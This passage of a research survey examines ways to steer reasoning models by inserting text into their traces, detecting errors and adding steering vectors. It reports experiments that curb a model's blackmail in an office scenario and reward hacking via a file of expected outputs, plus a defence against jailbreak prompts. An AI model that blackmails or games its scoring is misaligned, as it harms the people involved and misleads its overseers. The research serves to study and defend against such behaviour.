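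Insertion had a smaller advantage over a prompt with worked examples. Compared with the best number of examples for each model, it gained 12.4 points in the 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (76.0% against 63.6%), but lost 1.5 in QwQ-32B and 1.4 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The average gain was 6.7 points in the three R1 models and 0.3 in the other five. The paper's summary gives higher averages, 9.4% and 1.9%, which do not match those calculated from its results table. Insertion reduced length more consistently. Traces were 39% shorter on average than with worked examples, though only 1.6% shorter in Qwen3-8B.

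Zhang and colleagues applied the same pass rule to the trace and found larger gains. The trace score is less informative than it looks, because a trace fails if it mentions the old answer, even to reject it, and a short trace has fewer chances to mention it. On four-step questions where only the last fact was changed, the 14B R1 model gave the new answer 93.1% of the time, but only 19.4% of its traces passed. The inserted fact contains the new answer in these cases, so most of the failing traces presumably mentioned the old answer too.

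On three-step questions with one changed fact, the same model succeeded in 79.6% of cases when the changed fact was the first, 45.2% when it was the middle one and 83.0% when it was the last. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower rate for the middle fact to conflict with what the model already knows. But a model can copy the answer from a changed last fact, while it has to work out the rest of the chain from a changed middle one, which complicates the paper's account of which step is easiest to change.

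The results on timing are clearer. Insertions after the first sentence or first paragraph worked better than those near the end, and inserting the fact at the first mention of the trigger worked better than at the last. Inserting it at every mention was not the best method for most models, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that repeated interventions harm the model's reasoning. The bare fact did worst in every model, and a version rewritten to sound like the model's own reasoning did better. A change of pronoun is a much smaller disturbance than an abrupt, unexplained fact, which may explain why "you are" had only a small effect in the safety test.

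All of these claims are false, and the test rewards the model for accepting every one. That is reasonable if the operator has the right to set the premises of a question, but the test doesn't measure whether the model is selective about which claims it accepts.

### Letting a detector choose the moment

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, use a second model, a safety classifier, to decide when to insert guiding text. The classifier scores each reasoning step as the main model produces it. If the score falls below a threshold, their method, SafeThink, discards the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and samples a new step. They tested it on six models that reason about images and text, using prompts designed to get past the models' safety training.

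In one of these models, LlamaV-o1, the share of attacks that produced harmful content fell from 63.3% to 5.7%. Average accuracy across models on a visual mathematics test hardly changed, from 63.51% without the defence to 63.46% with it. Intervening only in the first one to three steps was usually enough, which fits the other experiments, where early insertions worked better.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that "Wait, think again" left the safety scores below the threshold, while "Wait, think safely" raised them above it. The phrases are almost the same length and interrupt the model in the same way, so the difference must come from the word "safely". This comparison is close to a placebo test, which few other experiments on inserted text include.

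The detector's value is less certain. A fixed safety sentence at the start of every trace left an average attack success rate of 31.8%, compared with 5.3% for SafeThink, but it also used different words, appeared only once and did not discard any steps. Ghosal and colleagues did not report inserting "Wait, think safely" into the first three steps of every run regardless of the detector's score. That might have stopped just as many attacks, in which case the detector's main use would be to leave harmless requests alone.

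### Targeted and random insertion

In 2026, another group of researchers removed the detector and put the guiding text in at random. They compared three methods:

- Targeted replacement watches for particular words, cuts the trace there and writes in a prepared sentence.
- Random insertion adds the same prepared text at arbitrary points, on average once every tenth of the trace.
- Resampling watches for the same words, but has the model rewrite the passage until they no longer appear, up to ten times.

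In one of their five settings, an office scenario where DeepSeek-R1 could resort to blackmail, the researchers tried to make it do so less often. The detector flagged words such as "leverage" and "pressure". Another setting involved reward hacking, where a model exploits the way a task is scored instead of doing the task. There the detector flagged "cheat" and the name of a file containing the expected outputs. The researchers measured how often the final output showed the desired behaviour, and varied the maximum number of edits per run.

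Random insertion worked best in most settings, including blackmail. Targeted replacement worked best only for reward hacking, perhaps because a model that mentions the file of expected outputs is very likely about to cheat, whereas the word "pressure" can occur in innocent reasoning. Resampling did not help in any setting, even with more edits allowed. Random insertion also outperformed a prompt that the researchers had refined over several rounds, though they ran each candidate wording only about five times.

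Resampling failed in the later experiment, although Macar and colleagues found that resampled sentences changed blackmail rates far more than handwritten ones, perhaps because the two experiments resampled for different purposes. Macar and colleagues kept only new sentences that expressed a wanted idea, such as doubt. The later experiment only rejected passages containing an unwanted word, and a model can stop writing "leverage" without giving up the plan. Macar and colleagues also counted how many times they had to resample before an idea stayed out of the trace. Statements of a plan were hard to remove, and removing them had large effects. SafeThink also found resampling insufficient, since the safest of up to 20 ordinary samples for the next step still did not reach the threshold.

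Handwritten text also had different effects in the two experiments, barely changing blackmail in one and reducing it in the other. Macar and colleagues added one sentence at a time, while random insertion could add several, so the number of insertions may explain the difference. However, some of the models and wordings differed too.

In most of the 30 failures of targeted replacement that the researchers examined in one setting, the detector had missed a differently worded version of the phrase. In a minority, the trace had changed as intended but the answer had not.

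### Separating timing from repetition

The success of random insertion suggests that an operator doesn't need to find the right moment. Timing may still matter, because the methods also differed in how much text they added. Random insertion used all its allowed edits in most runs. Targeted replacement edited the trace only if a listed phrase appeared, so with an allowance of five it might make one edit or none. It may have scored lower because it added fewer reminders, and repetition may matter more than timing.

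The researchers varied the density of random insertions in the blackmail setting from about one every 12% of the trace to one every 3%, and found similar results. If the usual limit on edits applied, the denser schedule mostly moved the insertions closer to the start without adding more, so this check provides little evidence about the effect of the number of insertions.

More conditions would settle the question. The table uses invented figures for how often a model avoids blackmail.

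| Condition | Avoids blackmail |
|---|---|
| No insertion | 40% |
| Neutral sentence of equal length, five random places in the trace | 45% |
| Guiding sentence, five times in the prompt | 60% |
| Guiding sentence, one random place in the trace | 62% |
| Guiding sentence, five random places in the trace | 80% |
| Guiding sentence, five places chosen by a detector | 81% |

In these figures, the meaning of the sentence adds 35 points (80 − 45), putting it in the trace rather than the prompt adds 20, and using it five times instead of once adds 18. The detector's timing adds only one point. With 100 runs per condition, chance alone could produce a difference of about 11 points between the last two rows, so detecting a small effect of timing would require many more runs.

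The number of times a detector fires varies between runs, so the experimenter has to match the counts. If the detector fires three times in one run, another run of the same prompt should receive three insertions at random places.

The neutral sentence also needs to be chosen carefully, because even irrelevant text can change the trace. When von Recum and colleagues replaced a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia, the rest of the trace grew by 53% to 665% on average, depending on the model. They also tested adding the single word "Wait" after each disruption on logic problems. When the disruption was the opening of an unrelated chain of reasoning early in the trace, adding the word raised the share of problems that models solved in most runs by 20.5 points. After other disruptions, the gain was usually under 3 points. A neutral sentence should therefore match the guiding one in tone and opening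 words as well as length. "I should continue with this task" would be a fairer control for "I should consider what is ethical here" than a sentence about the American Civil War.

None of these conditions tests whether the model can reject bad guidance. An experimenter could repeat them with a misleading sentence, such as "I should multiply all 16 eggs by $2" in the duck problem. If random insertion works because the model tends to follow any repeated sentence, it will probably make the model more likely to follow this one too. Random insertion would then have a high control effect but low selectivity.

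## Correct and misleading material in the trace

A reminder leaves the whole solution to the model, but an operator can also write part of a solution into the trace. In the duck problem, the inserted text might be a stronger model's correct line (3 + 4 = 7), someone's mistake (3 + 4 = 6), or several paragraphs about a different problem. A model that shares its trace with other writers has to build on the correct material and solve the problem despite the rest.

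Two large experiments tested this, and their results seem to conflict. Li and Goyal found that a distraction often derails even strong models, while von Recum and colleagues found that models nearly always recover from small disruptions. Both experiments tested QwQ-32B, so its results can help explain the difference.

### Continuing a trace that someone else has extended

Li and Goyal let a model M start on a question q, stop it after m tokens, add n tokens from another trace, and have M continue:

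(r′, a′) ~ M( · | q, [r_own, r_added])

Here r_own is the beginning of the model's own reasoning and r_added is the text from elsewhere. The model receives both as one continuous piece of its own reasoning, then produces the rest of the reasoning, r′, and an answer, a′. The sign ~ marks a random draw. A run succeeds if a′ matches the known answer.

The recoverability test uses problems that M can solve alone. The added text is the first fifth of a trace that M wrote for a different problem, so a model that finishes that trace will give a wrong answer. The text is inserted 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the way through the original trace, always at the end of a sentence, and is introduced with "Wait. Let me think". In one example, text about the age of the oldest sample that carbon-14 can date is inserted while a model is solving x = √(11 − 2x) + 4. The model continues with the carbon-14 problem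 and answers 350 years instead of x = 5.

The guidability test uses problems that M solves at most once in eight attempts. The added text is the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a trace by a stronger model (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B or QwQ-32B). It goes at the start of M's trace (m = 0), because anything M wrote first might already contain a mistake.

The experiment tested 15 open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,507 mathematics problems. It also tested 14 of them on 1,762 coding problems.

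### Recovery from a long distraction

The models recovered from the distraction in an average of 74.9% of runs on 200 mathematics problems that every model had solved in all eight attempts. The table gives the percentage of successful runs for five of the models, by where the distraction entered the trace.

| Model | Benchmark average | At the start | At 20% | At 80% | All five points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
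| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 97.0 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 98.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5 | 53.0 | 79.5 | 91.0 | 79.7 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 21.0 | 70.5 | 88.5 | 69.8 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 16.5 | 29.0 | 44.0 | 33.4 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 18.0 | 29.0 | 31.0 | 29.3 |

AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B pull the overall average down, and the other 13 models average 81.5%. Recovery was harder in coding, at 59.1% on average.

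Li and Goyal write that stronger models are often more fragile, but their results are only weak evidence for this. Across the 15 models, the correlation between benchmark average and recoverability in mathematics is only about −0.2, and it disappears without AM-Thinking-32B. In coding it is about −0.4, which could still be chance with 14 models. The results also give no evidence that models with high benchmark scores recover well.

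The position of the distraction mattered much more. A distraction at the very start did the most damage to all 15 models, even though a model usually spends its first paragraph restating the question. Li and Goyal suspected that later reasoning depends on this restatement, so they repeated the test but kept the original first paragraph. Average recovery from a distraction at the start rose from 55.9% to 84.5%. R1-Qwen-32B improved from 21.0% to 74.5%, and QwQ-32B from 53.0% to 64.5%.

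The restatement probably explains much of that gain, but the repeated test also changed scores for distractions inserted at 20% or later. It should have made no difference there, because those distractions already come after the first paragraph. LIMO-32B rose from 29.0% to 57.5% at the 20% point, and Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 95.5% to 66.0% at the 80% point. With 200 problems, these differences are too large to be due to chance, so the two versions of the test probably differed in some other way.

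Li and Goyal also varied the distracting text. When they doubled its length on problems chosen separately for each model, average recovery across the four insertion points that both versions share fell only from 51.4% to 47.5%. When they took the text from five other models instead of the model under test, average recovery on the 200 common problems fell slightly, from 74.9% to 74.4%.

Each model was tested on its own set of problems, including some it solves only part of the time. A model can return to such a problem and still fail it, so these scores depend on both its ability to recover and its ordinary skill. QwQ-32B recovered in 69.4% of runs on problems it had solved in all eight attempts, and in 35.0% on those it had solved only once.

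### Guidance on problems the model can't solve

Ten of the 15 models failed enough mathematics problems for a test of guidability. On the problems that all ten mostly failed, guidability averaged over the four lengths of guidance ranged from 3.0% for R1-Qwen-1.5B to 9.2% for R1-Qwen-32B. Given 80% of the guide's trace, R1-Qwen-32B solved 14.2% of these problems. Models did no better when the guide was the model whose traces they had been trained on.

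Scores were higher on the problems that each model failed individually, averaging 26.7%, but the guiding text already contained the right answer in 18.6% of cases. This share rose with the length of the guidance, reaching 46.2% for R1-Qwen-1.5B at the greatest length. At that length, the model answered correctly in only 43.0% of runs, so it must sometimes have given a wrong answer when the right one was already in its trace.

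Li and Goyal subtract the share of leaked answers from guidability, which leaves 8.1 points. This is only a rough estimate, because a model can fail even when given the answer. Guidability also doesn't subtract the model's success rate without guidance, which is an estimated 12.5% for a problem it solves once in eight attempts. The guidance could therefore steer the model less than the score suggests.

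For coding, Li and Goyal used a better comparison. They closed the trace right after the guidance, as in budget forcing, so that the model had to answer without any reasoning of its own. Across seven models, these forced answers were correct 40.6% of the time, compared with 46.7% when the models could continue reasoning. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from code or conclusions already in the guidance. At the greatest length, three of the seven models did slightly better when forced to answer immediately.

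The models may have used the guidance poorly because another model wrote it and the writing was unfamiliar. To check this, Li and Goyal gave models the beginnings of another model's correct traces for problems the models always solved alone. All 15 models still succeeded in at least 98% of runs, which shows that another model's correct text does little harm. Because the models already solved these problems every time, the test can't show whether they learn anything from such text.

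### What training does to recovery

To find out where weak recovery comes from, Li and Goyal trained small Qwen2.5 models on correct solutions from three teachers: AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B. The three groups of students had similar MATH500 scores and guidability. But after 300 training steps, the students of AM-Thinking-32B, the teacher with the poorest recovery, recovered significantly less often than the others. The gap appeared at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

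Every training trace was correct, so the students can't have learned the weakness from wrong solutions. Li and Goyal attribute it to the teacher's style of reasoning, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't identify which feature of that style is responsible.

Reinforcement learning largely removed the weakness. Li and Goyal took two students of AM-Thinking-32B that had stopped improving and trained them further by rewarding correct answers. Recoverability rose by 15.3 to 28.9 points and guidability by 8.3 to 8.7, while benchmark scores rose by 5.4 to 7.6. One possible reason, which Li and Goyal did not test, is that a model in reinforcement learning is trained on its own failed attempts, whereas a student that copies correct solutions never has to recover from a mistake. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee good recovery, since AM-Thinking-32B went through it and still recovers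 badly.

LIMO-32B had learned from only 817 selected examples, so the researchers also tested whether small training sets cause poor recovery. Training on small sets made recovery erratic, but not always worse. Versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in training had similar benchmark scores but differed greatly in how well they could recover. A developer who tests only one saved version of such a model could get a misleading result.

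### Seven small disruptions

Von Recum and colleagues changed much less of the trace. They stopped a model's correct trace at about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, made one of seven changes, and sampled eight continuations. Six of the changes affected a single step, while the seventh, paraphrasing, rewrote everything up to the stopping point. They tested nine models on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems, which produced about 2.9 million continuations.

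The table gives success rates in mathematics for three models, as the lowest and highest percentage across the five points.

| Change | QwQ-32B | R1-Qwen-14B | EXAONE-Deep-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | 98.5–99.4 | 99.0–99.8 | 99.5–99.8 |
| Paraphrase of the trace so far | 98.9–99.3 | 81.3–96.9 | 99.5–99.7 |
| Random characters in a step | 95.5–98.5 | 98.8–99.6 | 99.4–99.8 |
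| Paragraph from Wikipedia | 76.5–84.7 | 98.0–99.1 | 93.2–95.7 |
| Wrong step | 98.7–99.4 | 98.8–99.7 | 99.3–99.7 |
| False mathematical fact | 98.3–99.6 | 99.0–99.7 | 99.3–99.8 |
| Opening of an unrelated line of reasoning | 87.7–96.6 | 91.8–98.9 | 48.7–80.4 |

Most scores were close to the maximum, but each of these models had a particular weakness. Outright errors were among the changes the models handled best. QwQ-32B had more trouble with an encyclopaedia paragraph than with false mathematics, and EXAONE-Deep-32B often failed after a single sentence on another topic. Smaller models were less robust. R1-Qwen-1.5B, for example, succeeded in 81.6% to 93.3% of cases after a wrong step.

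Repeated errors made little difference to the strongest models. On logic problems, von Recum and colleagues inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B's accuracy was 99.8% after one wrong step and 99.1% after five, while R1-Qwen-1.5B's fell from 63.4% to 45.6%.

In another test, one model continued a disrupted trace that a different model had begun. When QwQ-32B continued traces from R1-Qwen-1.5B, it recovered on 97.1% of problems. R1-Qwen-1.5B recovered on 67.1% when continuing traces from QwQ-32B, about the same as the 65.3% on its own traces. Recovery in this test depended mainly on which model continued the trace, and a good start by a stronger model helped little.

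Paraphrasing caused the most consistent losses across models, even though it looks harmless. The losses were largest in the R1 models and a Nemotron model, and close to zero in QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B. GPT-5.1 judged that 93% of a sample of mathematics paraphrases kept the original meaning, so paraphrases that changed the argument might explain a few points of loss. They are unlikely to explain all of the gap of about 17 points between the paraphrase and a wrong step in R1-Qwen-14B at the earliest insertion.

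### Doubt as a means of recovery

In one of the test problems, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number that is 12 less than nine times the original. (The answer is 64, since 564 = 9 × 64 − 12.) When the experimenters inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine, R1-Qwen-14B wrote "Wait, no", went back to the wording of the problem and set up the right relation. When they inserted a correct step instead, the model also began with "Wait", but it kept the step after checking it on an example.

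Von Recum and colleagues measured doubt by having a language model label whether each of the 20 sentences after a change implied that something earlier was wrong or irrelevant. The share of sentences expressing doubt was 0.153 in undisturbed traces. It rose sharply after most changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. Runs that ended correctly contained slightly more doubt than runs that failed. After a paraphrase, the share was 0.076, half the normal level. Paraphrasing had removed most of the hesitant phrases, and the models continued in the same assured style.

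The absolute figures are uncertain because the labelling model sometimes flags sentences that express no doubt. In a check against 400 sentences, it wrongly flagged 24 of the 200 that expressed none, or 12%. If that rate held in ordinary traces, most of the 0.153 baseline would be false alarms. The rate can't hold everywhere, since paraphrased traces scored below 12% in total. The rise after a disruption and the fall after a paraphrase are more reliable than the baseline.

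Doubt accompanies recovery but may not cause it. Adding the word "Wait" on logic problems is a more direct test, because the model doesn't produce the sign of doubt itself. The addition helped mainly after the start of an unrelated line of reasoning and in certain models. For insertions at the 10% point, the gain averaged 10.9 points in EXAONE-Deep-32B, which had the most trouble with unrelated reasoning in mathematics, and 0.3 in QwQ-32B, which was already close to the maximum.

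If paraphrasing does harm by removing expressions of doubt, putting some back should reverse the harm. Adding "Wait" after a paraphrase raised the success rate by 3.0 points at the earliest insertion and 0.2 points at the latest. This only weakly supports the explanation, though one word may be too little to undo a change of style across the whole trace.

### The cost of recovery

A model can recover and still waste the operator's money by producing a longer trace. Von Recum and colleagues compared the length of each continued trace, excluding the inserted text, with that of the original. They report the change for each model and the averages across models. The averages are misleading because a few models skew them, as a comparison with the median shows.

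| Change | Mean change in length | Median change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | +50% | +6% |
| Paraphrase of the trace so far | +28% | −37% |
| Random characters in a step | +86% | +18% |
| Paragraph from Wikipedia | +229% | +158% |
| Wrong step | +58% | +16% |
| False mathematical fact | +64% | +20% |
| Opening of an unrelated line of reasoning | +96% | +35% |

Phi-4-reasoning-plus accounts for much of the difference. Its traces grew by 331% to 625%, depending on the change, and a correct step alone made them 404% longer. A correct step gives the model no error to recover from, so most of that growth must have another cause, perhaps the interruption itself. For a typical model, a correct step added 6% to the trace and a wrong one added 16%, so dealing with the error added about 10%. The exception is the Wikipedia paragraph, which made every model's traces much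 longer.

Paraphrasing shortened QwQ-32B's traces by 44% but left its accuracy at about 99%, so the model may have been checking more than these problems required. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter R1 models wrote about 60% less and lost accuracy, especially when the paraphrase came early.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

von Recum and colleagues' closest equivalent to Li and Goyal's distraction is the opening of an unrelated line of reasoning. QwQ-32B succeeded in 90.9% of cases after it, averaged over the five insertion points, against 79.7% in Li and Goyal's test. The conditions differed in several respects.

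| | Li and Goyal | von Recum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of distraction | First fifth of a trace | One sentence |
| Source | QwQ-32B, working on another problem | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, writing on a random topic |
| Problems | 200 that 15 models solved in all eight attempts | 600 that nine models solved |
| Earliest insertion | 53.0% (at the start) | 96.6% (at 10%) |
| Early insertion | 79.5% (at 20%) | 92.0% (at 30%) |
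| Latest insertion | 91.0% (at 80%) | 87.7% (at 90%) |

The position of the inserted text is the best-supported explanation for the gap. Only Li and Goyal inserted text before the model had written anything, and in their results QwQ-32B did by far the worst at that position. Excluding it raises the model's average in their test to 86.4%, which closes more than half of the gap.

Position doesn't fully explain the results, because the remaining trends run in opposite directions. QwQ-32B recovered more often from a late distraction in Li and Goyal's test, but less often in von Recum and colleagues'. One conjecture is that a long distraction near the start outweighs the little the model has written about the real problem, but has less influence once the solution is nearly complete. That would explain the rise in Li and Goyal's figures, but not the decline in von Recum and colleagues'.

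Length may matter, but neither experiment compared a sentence with a long passage from the same source. Li and Goyal doubled the length of the distraction, which lowered QwQ-32B's score by only about 3 points, but both versions were already long. In the other experiment, a Wikipedia paragraph harmed QwQ-32B's performance more than a single unrelated sentence did. This is consistent with an effect of length, but the paragraph also differed from the sentence in style and content.

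Li and Goyal only partly tested whether the source of the distracting text matters. QwQ-32B's score barely changed when the text came from other reasoning models (77.8% instead of 79.7%), so which reasoning model wrote it doesn't seem to matter. But a model may still be more likely to continue a half-finished solution to another mathematics problem than a remark about bias in machine learning, because the problem has an answer to find. No one has separated this effect from that of the text's length.

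The choice of problems should have made Li and Goyal's test easier. They used only problems that all 15 models solved in eight out of eight attempts, while von Recum and colleagues used olympiad problems and a looser filter. In Li and Goyal's experiment, QwQ-32B's recovery fell from 79.7% to 62.6% when they replaced these problems with a sample that included harder ones. The choice of problems therefore can't explain why Li and Goyal's scores are lower, and the true difference may be larger than the scores show.

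Differences in scoring may have widened the gap. Li and Goyal count individual runs, while von Recum and colleagues mainly count problems on which most of the eight continuations succeed. If every run had an 80% chance of success, about 94% of problems would meet that criterion. Von Recum and colleagues don't specify the criterion for their detailed QwQ-32B results, so the size of this effect is unknown.

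On this reading, the two experiments are compatible. A model can dismiss one odd sentence, or even several wrong steps, once it has begun to solve a problem, but lose track when a long passage arrives before it has restated the question. An operator can avoid this by letting the model write its first paragraph before adding anything.

### Errors the model makes itself

Planting errors lets an experimenter control the content and position of a mistake. In ordinary use, most mistakes in a trace are the model's own, and they tend to occur on problems that are hard for the model.

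*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) studied such errors in traces by R1-Qwen-1.5B on problems from AMC and AIME, two American mathematics competitions. Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each paragraph was valid, and people checked its judgments. More than 85% of failures began in the first 30% of the trace. In 43.5% of the failed traces, only one paragraph was invalid, and the model reasoned consistently from that mistake to a wrong answer, as in the duck problem after the error 3 + 4 = 6.

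Zhu and colleagues then deleted everything after the last valid paragraph and sampled new continuations from that point. In more than 20% of the failed traces, at least one continuation reached the right answer. Those failures came from an unlucky choice at one step, since the model could solve the problem from the same beginning without new information. In the other traces, no continuation succeeded, which may mean that the model lacked the necessary skill or needed more attempts.

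This figure is not comparable with recovery from a planted error. Von Recum and colleagues insert a wrong step and leave it in the trace, so the model has to notice it. Zhu and colleagues remove the wrong step, so the model only has to avoid repeating it, and one success among several attempts is enough. Their method also counts a paragraph as invalid only if its error prevents a right answer, which excludes mistakes the model made and later repaired. The same small model recovered from a planted wrong step in at least 81.6% of cases, but only on problems it had already solved, so that rate is weak evidence of how often it catches its own mistakes on harder ones.

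Entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, rose at the point where the model's own reasoning first went wrong. Zhu and colleagues use this rise as a warning sign in a method called GUARD. When entropy jumps at the beginning of a paragraph, GUARD generates three short continuations: one as normal, one starting with "Wait," and one starting with "Let me reconsider:". It keeps the one with the lowest average entropy.

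Late in a run, GUARD does the reverse and ends the thinking as soon as the model is about to write a word such as "Wait". Zhu and colleagues found that failed traces were much longer than successful ones, and they regard late hesitation as a sign of an unproductive search, whereas von Recum and colleagues associate doubt with success. Both results can be right, because a model that doubts a planted error on a solvable problem has a correct path to return to, but a model that keeps doubting its work on a hard problem may not.

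A model can also learn to backtrack from its own errors. Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, trained small Qwen3 models to choose at each step whether to continue, finish, or go back to a named earlier step. During training, a program that checks each step exactly marks the failed attempts, and the method turns each of them into an example of where to go back to. The best target is the latest step from which a solution is still possible, because a later step would keep the error and an earlier one would discard useful work.

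One task is a maze in which the model sees only the exits from its current position, so a permitted move may lead to a dead end several moves later. The new method raised the share of solved mazes by 72.7 percentage points compared with a model trained only on correct solutions. The gains were 17 and 18 points on two sets of small Sudoku puzzles and 13 points on a block-stacking task.

These results fit Li and Goyal's suggestion that models learn to recover by seeing failures. They also suggest that reinforcement learning may not be essential, because Beresnev and colleagues trained on fixed examples. But their tasks have exact rules, and when the model decides to go back, the software deletes the failed steps from the context. When a reasoning model continues after a planted error, the error stays in its context.

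### Matched corrections on the same problem

Li and Goyal measured something close to each of the two rates behind selectivity, but on problems of very different difficulty. R1-Qwen-32B had a guidability of 9.2% on problems it can hardly solve, and it failed to recover in 30.2% of runs on problems it always solves. The difference of −21 points therefore doesn't show that the model follows bad material more readily than good. The distraction in the recoverability test also concerns a different question, so it isn't a wrong correction.

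The experiment by von Recum and colleagues comes closer, because it inserts a correct step and a wrong step at the same points in the same problems. QwQ-32B answered correctly in about 99% of cases with either. This shows that wrong steps don't mislead it, but not how readily it uses correct ones, because it could already solve every problem. A model that ignored all inserted text would get the same score. The newer work on natural errors doesn't measure how readily a model uses correct steps either, since Zhu and colleagues delete the error without correcting it, and Beresnev and colleagues train the model to backtrack on its own.

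Problems that a model solves in about half of its attempts would allow a direct comparison of right and wrong corrections, because each problem yields both correct and failed traces. The experimenter could insert a right correction into the failed traces, such as "No, 3 + 4 = 7" in the duck problem, and a wrong one into the correct traces, such as "No, 3 + 4 = 6", while keeping the model, problem, position and the rest of the wording the same. Rerunning the model from each of these points with a neutral sentence instead would show how often the answer changes without a correction.

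## Changing the model's internal activations

A correction such as "No, 3 + 4 = 7" must address a specific mistake. An operator who only wants a model to be more careful, or to stop rechecking a finished sum, may have nothing that specific to write. An operator with access to the model's weights can instead change its activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs, and let the model write the trace itself.

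### Making a steering vector

The usual tool is a steering vector, which an experimenter builds from examples. One set of activations comes from moments when the model shows a behaviour, such as backtracking (dropping one approach to try another). The other set comes from moments when it doesn't. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

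In later runs, the software replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with h + αv at every token. A negative strength α should make the behaviour rarer.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the activations at two backtracking tokens are (3, 2) and (5, 0), which average (4, 1), and those at two ordinary tokens are (0, 1) and (2, 1), which average (1, 1). The vector is the difference between the averages, (3, 0). If a new token has the activation (1, 2) and α is 0.5, the software adds half the vector, giving (2.5, 2). The first number, which separates the two kinds of token, moves halfway from the ordinary average to the backtracking one, and the second stays the same. Later layers compute from the changed numbers, but the arithmetic doesn't show how the text will change, so experimenters have to generate new runs and count how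 often the model backtracks.

### Steering backtracking and doubt

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) made such vectors for three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking, and GPT-4o labelled passages of the resulting traces with six behaviours. Restating the task and drawing deductions were about as common in ordinary models, so the team steered only the other four: backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing an idea on examples, and bringing in outside knowledge.

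Venhoff and colleagues chose the layer by estimating, for every layer, how much adding its vector just before a labelled passage would change the model's probabilities for the next token. Measuring this exactly would require a separate computation for each layer and passage, so they approximated it from gradients. The effect peaked in the middle layers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they chose layer 12 of 32 for all four behaviours. Some early layers also scored well, but they did not use them because those layers' vectors mostly reflected particular words.

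On 50 new tasks, adding a vector raised the share of tokens that showed the behaviour, and subtracting it lowered the share. The paper gives the size of these changes only in a chart. The chart covers only behaviour, so it doesn't show whether a model that backtracked more also got more answers right.

The same method can show where a behaviour comes from. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared R1-Llama-8B with its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the reasoning model's traces through both models and computed a backtracking vector from each model's activations at layer 10. The two vectors were similar, with a cosine of about 0.74.

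Either vector made the reasoning model backtrack more, and the one from the base model worked about as well as the other. Neither made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already computes the signal and that training for reasoning taught the model to backtrack in response to it. A vector's effect therefore depends on which model it is added to, even when two models represent the same thing in nearly the same way.

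This result relies on a crude measure, the share of words in the trace that are "wait" or "hmm", and a base model might change its approach without using either. But the vector doesn't work simply by making "wait" more likely, because its direct contribution to the scores of such words was not significantly positive. The best vectors also came from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence.

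Ward and colleagues also tested several controls, including random noise and a vector made from deduction steps. The backtracking vector had a much larger effect than any of them, but the noise also noticeably increased the use of "Wait". The finding is based on a single pair of models. The backtracking direction also often appeared in activations where no backtracking followed, so it is probably one of several causes of backtracking.

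### Examples that don't show the behaviour

All of this depends on finding moments when the model really shows the behaviour. SEAL, a method that takes less effort than labelling, looks for paragraphs containing words such as "wait", "verify" or "alternatively" and treats them as reflection or a change of strategy. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how reliable those moments are. They took 541 of them from the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model's traces on 100 mathematics problems, cut each trace just before the paragraph, and sampled ten new continuations of up to 128 tokens from each cut.

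In 292 cases (54%), the behaviour did not return in any of the ten continuations. It returned in at least eight of them in only 36 cases, and on average it returned in 16.7% of continuations. Most of the examples therefore came from places where the model would usually have done something else.

Zhuang and colleagues explain the harm with a simple model. If δ is the true direction of the behaviour and the average chance of it at the collected moments is p, then

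expected vector ≈ p · δ

In the two-number example, δ is (3, 0). If only one collected moment in six is genuine, the difference between the averages shrinks to (0.5, 0), but random errors in the averages don't shrink with it. An error of 0.5 in the second number would turn (3, 0) by about 9 degrees, to (3, 0.5), but would turn (0.5, 0) by 45 degrees, to (0.5, 0.5). Scaling the vector back up doesn't restore its direction.

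To fix this, they kept only the 36 stable moments, which raised the average chance to about 0.9. They then used the vector to suppress reflection on MATH-500, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The model solved 18.2% of the problems without steering, 42.6% with the vector from all 541 moments, and 49.6% with the vector from the 36 stable ones. Weighting each moment in proportion to its stability gained only 2.2 points over the unfiltered vector.

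Vectors from five random sets of 36 moments averaged 42.5%, so the gain doesn't come from having fewer examples. This control also casts some doubt on the explanation. If random error were the main problem, a vector from 36 random moments should have done worse than one from all 541, since averages over fewer examples are less precise, but it did equally well. The unstable moments may have shifted the vector in a consistent wrong direction, which adding more of them would not correct.

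The main test allowed 4,096 tokens and also removed the part of the vector that represented the topic of the questions. Accuracy was 60.8% without steering, 73.4% with the SEAL vector and 78.4% with the new vector. The new vector also raised the accuracy of two related models of the same size by 15.4 and 8.6 points. Adding "use less reflection" to the prompt raised accuracy to 67.2%, more than a third of the gain from the new vector, even though reflection is supposed to resist prompts.

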